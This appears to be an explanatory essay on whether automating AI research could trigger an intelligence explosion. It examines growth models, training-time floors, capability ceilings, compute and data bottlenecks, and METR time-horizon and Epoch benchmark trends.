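Ho and Whitfill propose testing how much software progress comes from better training data. Researchers could train models with older and newer algorithms on both older and newer data, then compare the results. If most of the gain came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely, since AI systems might not be able to improve data the way they improve algorithms.

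They also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each team discovers. If teams with large budgets discovered only slightly more than teams with small ones, that would mean researchers can make progress without many experiments, so AI could speed up research on a fixed stock of chips. A large difference would mean that the historical r is too high to use for predicting such a speedup. A third set of experiments would check whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, small runs could replace many of the large ones.

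Cunningham and colleagues propose varying how much labour and computing teams receive. They admit this would be expensive, but AI systems could stand in for some of the people. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Their answers about doubling researchers would bear on λ, although managers' guesses are a poor substitute for results. Measuring β would take longer, because it requires keeping a team of fixed size on the same problem and seeing how quickly its gains shrink.

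One reader of Ho and Whitfill's proposal thought researchers should instead study what prevents AI systems from doing research at all, such as their need for large amounts of data and their difficulty with unfamiliar problems. That would test whether AI can supply the labour, while the experiments are meant to measure what the labour would achieve if it can. The feedback loop depends on both. The experiments are also limited in practice, because checking whether a method works at the largest scale takes a training run that only a handful of companies can afford.

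## How long each round of improvement takes, and where growth stops

The return to research compares improvement with effort, but doesn't specify how long each round of improvement takes. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, based a forecast on the length of these rounds in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). He noted that the price of computing halved about every four years, and credited the progress to a few thousand scientists and engineers. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial scientists as human ones, the next halving would take only two years, and cheaper computing would allow still more artificial scientists.

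Ord gives the simplest form of the idea. Suppose AI systems do all the work of doubling the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The systems run twice as fast on the new computers, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computing speed in the model becomes infinite.

Solomonoff's own equations are more complicated because they include the cost of the artificial scientists. If a year's spending can buy as much capacity as the whole human community has, at the starting price, then capacity in the model becomes infinite in a little under five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because computing keeps getting cheaper.

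Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that date, and expected research capacity to grow a hundredfold instead. He thought the weakest assumption was that prices would keep falling exponentially. They had done so only because new technologies kept replacing old ones, and he called trust in technologies not yet discovered "a faith based on performance of the past". Kurzweil's argument from successive S-curves also assumes that new technologies will keep replacing old ones.

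A finite-time singularity requires far less than a doubling of speed in every round. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models a loop in which computers produce new knowledge and that knowledge improves computers. Growth was only exponential when total computing power rose in proportion to knowledge, but the model had a finite-time singularity when computing power rose with the square of knowledge. Moravec was surprised that the threshold for a singularity was so low.

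The table shows the same boundary in terms of successive generations of machines. The first round takes two years, and a machine ten times as fast completes its round in a tenth of the time.

| Speed of the nth generation | First 10 rounds | First 1,000 rounds | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| n times the first | 5.9 years | 15.0 years | no end |
| n^1.01 times the first | 5.8 years | 14.5 years | 201 years |
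| n² times the first | 3.1 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| twice the one before | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |

In the third row, the 101st generation is only 2 per cent faster than the 100th, yet infinitely many rounds fit into 3.3 years. Shrinking percentage gains therefore do not rule out a singularity, as long as they shrink slowly enough.

### When a growth equation reaches infinity

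Ord gives a general test for equations of the form dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is the speed of improvement at level A and always stays above zero. A small step of size dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up all the steps from the starting level A₀ gives the time of the whole climb:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

If A grows at rate f(A), the time it takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from A's starting value to infinity. The model reaches infinity in finite time only if this integral is finite. For f(A) = A² and a starting value of 1, the integral is 1, so A becomes infinite at time 1. For f(A) = A, every doubling takes equally long, so A keeps growing but never reaches infinity.

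Kurzweil's equation, with f(A) = A log A, lies between the two. A grows faster than any exponential because each squaring of A takes the same time, but infinitely many squarings would take infinite time, so there is no singularity. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm restores the singularity. With f(A) = A(log A)², each squaring takes half as long as the last, as each doubling does in the simplified version of Solomonoff's model.

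The gap between exponential growth and a singularity is therefore very narrow in equations of this kind. Ord thinks growth could fall in this gap if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution were proportional to the logarithm of A, because researchers learned a little from one another. But he admits that even mild duplication of effort, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, could move growth out of it.

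A quantity can reach a singularity without growing fast along the way. For example, a quantity that starts at zero and grows according to dA/dt = e^A, with t in years, reaches infinity after exactly one year. One second before that, it is only about 17.

### Improvement in separate rounds

These equations assume that every gain starts helping with the next one immediately. In practice, an AI system has to find an improvement, and someone has to test it and build it into a new system, before the new system can help find the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time" and argues that it matters more than the size of the gains.

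Suppose each round of improvement takes exactly one year and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. If A instead grew continuously at a rate of A² per year, it would reach infinity after one year. With yearly rounds, A is only 2 by then, and it remains finite at every later date because only finitely many rounds have taken place and each has added a finite amount. Its average doubling time still falls from a year in the first round to about five weeks in the fifth. Doubling times that shrink towards zero therefore indicate super-exponential growth, but they do not show that a singularity is coming.

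Under Ord's theorem, improvement that comes in rounds must meet two conditions to produce a singularity. The round times must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and the gains must add up without limit.

He illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. The total time is infinite, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The total time is finite, but the gains still add up without limit, so A becomes infinite in that time.

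The mathematical distinction between the two cases is exact, but it is a poor guide to which process would transform the world sooner. Starting from 1, the first quantity grows to a 620-digit number in just over two years. The second takes more than a century to reach its singularity, and after 100 years it has grown by only about 500.

### What keeps rounds from getting shorter

Ord thinks the time each round of improvement takes is very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on chips, could take decades. A better method of pretraining takes months to produce results. An AI system can take only seconds to redesign its scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and organises its work. But the fastest feedback loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research. A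 model that kept rewriting its scaffold would probably soon run out of useful changes until someone improved the model itself.

Training a new model from scratch is the most obvious delay for software. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, puts it at about three months for a leading model. It assumes that, without retraining, the pace of AI research would double after about five doublings of software. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the training time, which they can do by using one doubling of training efficiency to shorten the run instead of to improve the model. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes only about 20 per cent longer. If the pace of research would double after just one doubling without retraining, retraining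 raises the requirement to two.

This estimate assumes that training runs get shorter gradually as AI takes over research. If AI takes over suddenly while runs are still long, the delay is longer. The next table shows how many months pass between full automation and infinitely good software in Forethought's simple model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
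|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Forethought considers an intelligence explosion in less than ten months unlikely if training runs are long at the start, unless developers find large gains that need no retraining. In a separate discussion, it suggested seeking such gains through better scaffolds and prompts, short rounds of fine-tuning, and new ways to edit an existing model. Developers could also use part of any gain in training efficiency to shorten runs and the rest to improve the model. If efficiency rose 30-fold, they could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model. They would have good reason to shorten runs, because a model that took months to train would be out of date when it was finished.

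In the two columns with retraining, software can become infinitely good only because the model sets no minimum time for training. Forethought argues that training time could eventually approach zero as long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last, but that condition is too weak. Runs of 60, 45, 37.5 and 33.75 days get shorter every time, but if the pattern continues they never go below 30 days. Even runs that approach zero can shrink too slowly for a singularity, as in the first row of the table of machine generations. Retraining could therefore prevent a singularity even if, as Forethought concludes, it only delays acceleration.

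### Why a floor can turn acceleration into a faster exponential

Suppose each round makes an AI system 10 per cent better, the first round takes a year, and each later round takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into ten years, so in this model the system becomes infinitely good at the ten-year mark. Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. Rounds shrink to a month after about nine years, when the system is ten times as good as at the start. After that it improves by 10 per cent a month, which makes it slightly more than three times as good each year. At the ten-year mark it is only about 23 times as good as at the start.

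In this example the growth rate climbs from 10 per cent a year to more than 200 per cent, then stays there. Growth is then exponential, with a doubling time of about seven months, compared with about seven years at the beginning.

The result assumes that every round brings the same percentage gain. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would eventually become linear. If the percentage gain rose from round to round, as in the example with A², growth would keep accelerating despite the floor. Ord finds a constant percentage plausible but gives no direct evidence for it, and the true figure depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. So a floor on generation time is a much stronger argument against a singularity than against accelerating growth.

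Ord told Rob Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that self-improvement would probably not set off an intelligence explosion, though he still considered one credible. He thinks much depends on whether progress comes mainly from many small adjustments, which current AI may be able to make, or from rare new ideas, which in his view it has not yet shown it can produce.

### How high the ceiling might be

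Even exponential growth must eventually stop. An ideal reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict every chaotic system. The solar system has only one star to supply energy, and expanding beyond it would be slow. Ord thinks growth could level off far below such limits, because the best possible silicon chip or neural network may be much less capable than other designs could be. Training data may also lack information needed for some skills, although Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that this would only slow the process. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels.

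Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how much more efficient AI software could become before reaching its ceiling. They estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 calculations, and assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28. Matching human learning would then be a ten-thousandfold gain in efficiency. They allow for larger gains because the brain receives little data for its size, and because even an expert in machine learning spends most of life learning other things. Their final range is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or a gain of between a millionfold and ten-quadrillionfold. They acknowledge that this involves a fair amount of guesswork. A range this wide supports little more than the view that the ceiling is probably not close.

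Acceleration could end long before growth does. Davidson and Houlden assume that the return to research falls by the same amount with every doubling of software performance and reaches zero at the ceiling. In their central case, it starts at 1.2 and drops to 1 after a sixth of the doublings, after which progress slows. If the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, software has improved only about 50-fold by then. With their central values, a doubling at that point takes just 10 to 15 per cent less time than the first. Most of the speed-up comes at the start, when AI takes over the research and software progress becomes eight times as fast.

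Ord combines the floor and the ceiling into a possible sequence of phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once the rounds cannot get much shorter, growth continues as a faster exponential, then levels off near the ceiling in an S-curve. A hyperbola might fit the accelerating phase well and still give completely wrong predictions for the next one.

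### What short-run measurements can settle

Capability can grow at an ever-increasing percentage rate and still be finite at every date. Suppose it grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, and the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month. Capability would then grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which never becomes infinite. A forecaster who saw only the first three months and knew only the equation dA/dt = kA^p would wrongly conclude that p is above 1 and that a singularity lies ahead.

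Ord argues that no stretch of measurements can show whether a process has a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, because the answer depends on the process's whole future course. Growth that is slow now could speed up later, or the reverse. In the table of machine generations, the first two rows differ by less than 4 per cent after a thousand rounds, although only the second reaches infinity. Ord still counts measured acceleration as some evidence for an explosion. He suggests also tracking how quickly generation times are falling and how much further they could fall, and thinks governments might require leading AI companies to report them.

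Progress could become dangerously fast without following any of these unusual curves. If AI made research ten times as fast and it then stayed at that pace, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers alone would make in a decade, and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

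## Compute, data and other inputs that could hold the loop back

AI cannot make research ten times as fast if it speeds up too little of the work. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the work in a 100-day project 100 times as fast as people did, and the rest takes as long as before. The project now takes 0.9 days for AI's part and 10 days for the rest, so it goes about 9 times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still go only 10 times as fast, as in Thorstad's example of a bottleneck. If AI could do 99 per cent of the work at the same hundredfold speed, the project would go about 50 times as fast. Once AI is fast, the share of the work it can do matters much more than further gains in speed.

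In this example the unchanged tenth of the work takes 92 per cent of the time. In 1967 the economist William Baumol described a similar pattern in whole economies. Farming and manufacturing became so productive that their share of the economy shrank, while slower-improving sectors, probably including many services, took up more of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this to automation and conclude that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Charles Jones, one of the three, now calls such inputs "weak links". In *AI and Our Economic Future*, he writes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. He still thinks that automating intelligence could well accelerate economic growth, but more slowly than one would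 expect from the raw numbers.

### Whether more thinking can replace more computing

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it does not. AI research uses labour, human or artificial, and experimental compute, the computing power used to test ideas. A team that is short of chips can design its experiments more carefully, choose the most informative ones and run them at a smaller scale. Labour can therefore make up for some of the missing compute, but not all of it, because the team eventually has to test its ideas.

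Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use σ per cent more computing per worker. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. A standard formula for research effort F, with experimental compute E and labour L, is

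F = (γE^s + (1 − γ)L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ,

and γ is the weight of computing. The table shows how much research effort rises if labour increases while the stock of chips stays the same, starting from equal amounts and equal weights.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
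| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

At σ = 0.5, a million AI researchers would achieve hardly more than a hundred. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when a feedback loop running on a fixed stock of chips would accelerate. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates when the return to research, r, is above 1, the same condition as without a bottleneck. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight of labour must exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill counted computing as two-thirds of research effort, which leaves one-third for labour, so r would have to exceed 3, far above most estimates for software. If σ is below 1, progress speeds up only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a human team of constant size would then make accelerating progress even without AI.

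### Two estimates that point opposite ways

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, from how much of each OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies used far more of it per employee. In a model that measures computing in raw calculations, σ is 2.58, which makes labour and computing strong substitutes.

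But the companies' main AI models also grew much larger, so an experiment at close to full size needed more calculations every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another economic model, which counts how many near-full-size experiments a company can afford. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. With this model, their estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

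The disagreement is about whether small experiments are enough. If researchers can learn what they need from small training runs, a large AI workforce can achieve a lot with the chips it has. If experiments have to grow along with the leading models, a larger workforce soon runs out of chips to test its ideas on. Better algorithms do not relieve this shortage, because they make the experiments and the final training run more powerful in the same proportion. An AI that was better than people at predicting large-scale results from small ones would relieve it.

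Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research compute that year for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. Both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates could be wrong if the true ratio changed over time, though a constant ratio other than one-third would not affect them. The estimate based on experiments is especially vulnerable, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed.

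The estimate based on raw calculations is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices in a different way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold but within about one standard error of it. They nevertheless describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on computing "mixed", which seems right.

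### Whether better algorithms need larger training runs

A company might run all the experiments it wants and still gain little from them if its final training runs stopped growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had made language models more efficient. They started from the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

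Researchers took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing the model then needed to perform as well. Most components had brought less than a twofold gain. All the tested changes together brought a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding generous estimates for untested inventions still left the total gain below 100-fold.

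The missing gains seem to depend on scale. Most language models now use a design called the transformer, which replaced an older one, the LSTM, after 2017. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at a low standard of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. If that trend held up to the scale of 2023 training runs, the advantage would be about 350-fold. A better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training text gives a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a total gain of about 3,360-fold, and these two changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. For a very small training run, the gain over the whole period might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

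The largest model the researchers trained had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the 2023 figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments. The figures also depend on how well the researchers tuned the LSTMs, which few people had studied at larger sizes.

If the finding holds, it weakens the evidence that software can improve by itself. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that invents nothing and trains the same kind of model every year with more and more computing power. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Some of the measured growth in efficiency may therefore come from growing computing budgets, and would stop if those budgets stopped growing. Inventions that help only at large scale are also hard to recognise in small experiments, which supports the more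 pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two models.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T.

If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable. Raising A further has no effect until T grows too. But they also offer a more hopeful explanation of the finding. Researchers may have invented methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to get larger. If the supply of chips were fixed, researchers would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. No one can tell from the record how well that would work, because leading companies have never had to try it.

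### How much of the progress comes from data

Most measures of algorithmic efficiency include improvements in training data, which is why Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that the usual name, "algorithmic progress", is probably a misnomer. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, claims that data account for a large fraction of the gains of the preceding three years. He recalls few purely algorithmic inventions with a massive effect. The most important, in his view, was training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and even that depends on having good problems. His claim is mostly a judgement from experience in the field.

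In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from newer models with the gains from newer data. The older model was GPT-2 and the newer one was OLMo-2. The older data was about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, and the newer data was a much larger and more carefully filtered collection from 2025. Most of the improvement came from the data, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

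Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from data at no more than threefold, which seems to contradict this, but both results could be right for their own periods. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so Patel and Han's comparison starts after the invention that Gundlach and colleagues found most important. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data, and they acknowledge that the newest datasets could have larger effects.

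The effect on the feedback loop depends on whether AI can produce better data. AI already helps to filter web pages; the makers of the 2025 collection trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. But filtering may be a one-time gain, because there are only so many bad pages to remove. Cunningham and colleagues think the supply of problems and exercises for later training could grow more easily, and that AI systems could help to design them. Data are likely to be scarcest where nobody has written down how to do the work and nobody can check quickly whether an answer is right.

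### Human judgement and work that is easy to check

Research also needs people to decide which problems are worth pursuing, an ability that researchers often call taste. If AI never acquires it, human judgement will limit the pace of research, and adding more AI labour will not help. A better AI, however, may take over some of the work that still needs people. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), technology both increases the research each chip does and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

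If the tasks are perfect complements and there is enough AI labour for everything AI can do, people concentrate on the remaining tasks. Halving the share of tasks that only humans can do then doubles total research effort. If each doubling of efficiency halves that share, the loop still accelerates whenever r is above 1. If each doubling cuts the share by only 29 per cent, r must exceed 2. Hard tasks can therefore slow the loop without stopping it, provided AI keeps taking them over fast enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reaches a similar conclusion, but describes the evidence as indirect. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also leaves out any shortage of training or experimental compute.

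AI will probably take over some tasks much sooner than others. A program meant to run faster is easy to check by timing it, while a new network design may show its value only after an expensive training run. AI can learn from thousands of attempts to speed up a program in the time it takes to judge one new network design.

Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce "growth spurts". Suppose AI can improve the processes that use 90 per cent of the computing in a training run, but not the process that uses the other 10 per cent. AI makes those processes 2 times as efficient in the first year, 4 times in the second, 8 times in the third and 16 times in the fourth.

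| Year | Efficiency of the part AI improves | Overall efficiency | Overall growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 82% |
| 2 | 8 | 4.7 | 159% |
| 3 | 64 | 8.8 | 86% |
| 4 | 1,024 | 9.9 | 13% |

Overall growth nearly doubles in the second year and has almost stopped by the fourth, even though AI is improving its own part faster than ever. Some parts also have little room to improve. A program that uses half of a chip's full speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

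AI can run out of useful ideas even on work that is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues report an experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending. The returns to human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence of how later systems will do.

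Cunningham and colleagues think that the narrow capabilities that improve AI are more likely to accelerate in the near term than the broad ones that most economic work requires. AI might then solve famous problems in mathematics and write excellent software while improving slowly at messier work. But a narrow system could also discover how AI could learn from far fewer examples. That would help with nearly everything, so progress would broaden quite suddenly.

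### Loops that could relieve the shortages

Most of these bottlenecks depend on some input staying fixed. Over several years, AI could help engineers design better chips, and companies could spend AI revenue on buying more. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) study such connected loops in a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* The numbers below are invented to show how their condition for explosive growth works.

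| A 1 per cent rise in the level of | raises the speed of software improvement by | raises the speed of hardware improvement by |
|---|---|---|
| software | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| hardware | 0.5% | 0.6% |

By itself, software would have a growth exponent of 0.8 and hardware one of 0.6. Both are below 1, so progress in either field alone would slow down. But each also helps the other. Under a test from Cunningham and colleagues, two such fields accelerate together if the product of their cross-effects is larger than the product of their shortfalls from 1. Here the cross-effects give 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and the shortfalls give 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the combined system accelerates. Davidson and his co-authors derive a condition for any number of fields. The table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the joint strength of all the loops, must exceed 1. In this example it is 1.1.

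The same condition applies to loops through the economy. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more training compute and data, and these make AI more capable still, even without better algorithms. Extra chips also speed up research. Cunningham and colleagues show that these effects add to the strength of the software loop, so together they could produce acceleration even if software alone would not.

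This is a good answer to the claim that one weak loop rules out acceleration, but a weaker answer to the bottleneck argument, because the condition holds only for the current strength of each effect. If inputs are complements, the effects of software shrink as software gets further ahead of hardware, and the combined number can fall below 1 again. Cunningham and colleagues also assume, in their version with economic loops, that stocks of chips and data eventually grow in proportion to output. One company can buy more chips without changing their price much, but when all AI companies try to do so at once, they bid up the price until someone builds more factories.

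Building data centres takes time and requires electricity, land and public consent. In the United States, local opposition ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. For such reasons, they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. A shortage of chips might therefore halt a software explosion for a few years, until supply caught up.

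The loop through revenue is already working inside AI companies, whose revenues have roughly tripled each year. But the companies still fund most of their spending with outside investment, so the loop depends on investors continuing to expect large profits. The loop is hard to see in the wider economy. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

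Halperin, who co-wrote the paper, also warns that AI research could "run out of GDP". If spending on AI started at 1 per cent of world output and tripled every year, it would exceed all of today's output in a little over four years. Spending could keep growing at that rate only if AI made the rest of the economy grow much faster before then.

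## What measured AI progress shows

By late 2026 none of these shortages had visibly stopped AI from improving. Two measures of AI ability have risen steeply over several years. METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into a single score. Growing budgets could explain these increases as easily as AI improving itself.

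### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This length indicates how hard the task is, not how long the AI works on it. Kwa, West and colleagues developed the method at METR and described it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled professionals on the majority. The shortest tasks take a few seconds, such as picking out a type of file by its name, and the longest take 30 hours. AI models then attempted the same tasks, and a program scored the results.

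For each model they fitted a curve that amounts to

odds of success = (h/t)^β,

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even. In the 2025 data, the tasks that models completed 80 per cent of the time were typically about a fifth as long as h. A model with a two-hour horizon would then have an 80 per cent chance on a 24-minute task and roughly a 35 per cent chance on a four-hour one.

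These percentages are averages over very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The hours also measure how long tasks take people who are new to a project. When METR tried the method on real fixes to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the AI results fitted the contractors' times better. Using staff hours would make every horizon much shorter, but the doubling time would stay the same if all the horizons shrank by the same factor.

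Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic because mistakes rarely have consequences and resources are rarely limited. Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this objection by rating the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on these as on the less messy ones. Witkin's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the number of hours METR reports, but less so the trend.

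### How fast horizons have grown

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's later estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is 12 hours.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but estimates for the years since 2024 are much shorter:

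| Models covered | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | METR's, at 50% success | 207 days (95% interval 166–240) |
| 2019 to early 2025 | METR's, at 80% success | 204 days |
| 2024 | METR's, at 50% success | 143 days |
| late 2023 to 2024 | SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes | about 70 days |
| since 2024, as estimated in early 2026 | METR's enlarged set | about 110 days |

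The last row converts a figure from *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post that compares tenfold growth a year with roughly threefold growth a year before 2024. The figure for SWE-bench Verified may be too short because people estimated how long each task would take an engineer familiar with the code, and they may have underestimated the easier tasks most.

Errors in the horizons are largely shared between models. If METR happens to choose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon looks longer, but the slope of the trend hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

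That protection is weaker for the newest models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit on its ability, and the confidence interval for its time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. If GPT-5's estimate of three hours is exactly right, the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 six months later means that the horizon doubled every three months. At 5 hours it would have doubled in about eight months, and at 66 hours about every six weeks. The data for this model therefore fit both the old trend and a sharp acceleration. Lee concludes that the apparent speed-up of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

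On 3 March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 and a half hours in February and 12 hours by April. On 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had not published horizons for several other recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

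### One test saturates, many tests can be joined

Most AI tests are useful for only a few years, because models go from failing nearly everything to solving nearly everything. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many such tests into one long series, and the ECI uses their method. They assume that a model with capability C, taking a test of difficulty D, gets a score of

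1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α is larger if the test's questions are all about equally hard. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Models that have taken both an easy and a hard test reveal how far apart the two tests are, so the method can compare models that never took the same one. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests. They used neither release dates nor computing power, so the fitting method does not build in any trend over time.

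The formula also shows how a single test can hide a steady trend. Suppose capability rises by a constant 0.55 units a year and α is 4. Models could then score 1 per cent on a test in the first year, 10 per cent in the second, and 50, 90 and 99 per cent in the next three. Although capability rises at the same rate throughout, someone who saw only the first three scores would think progress was accelerating, and someone who saw only the last three would think it was slowing.

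FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was among the most difficult tests in the data at the end of 2025. While models solve almost none of such a test, their scores give little indication of how much they must improve to do well. Ho and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. Once models solve nearly all the problems, the score can barely record further progress. A jump from near zero to near 100 per cent on Tier 4 therefore shows that models passed through its range of difficulty, but steady progress would also produce such a jump.

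On the combined scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, o1 scores 2.28 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The public index rescales these numbers, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). On that index, 0.55 units is roughly 13 to 16 points, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the anchor.

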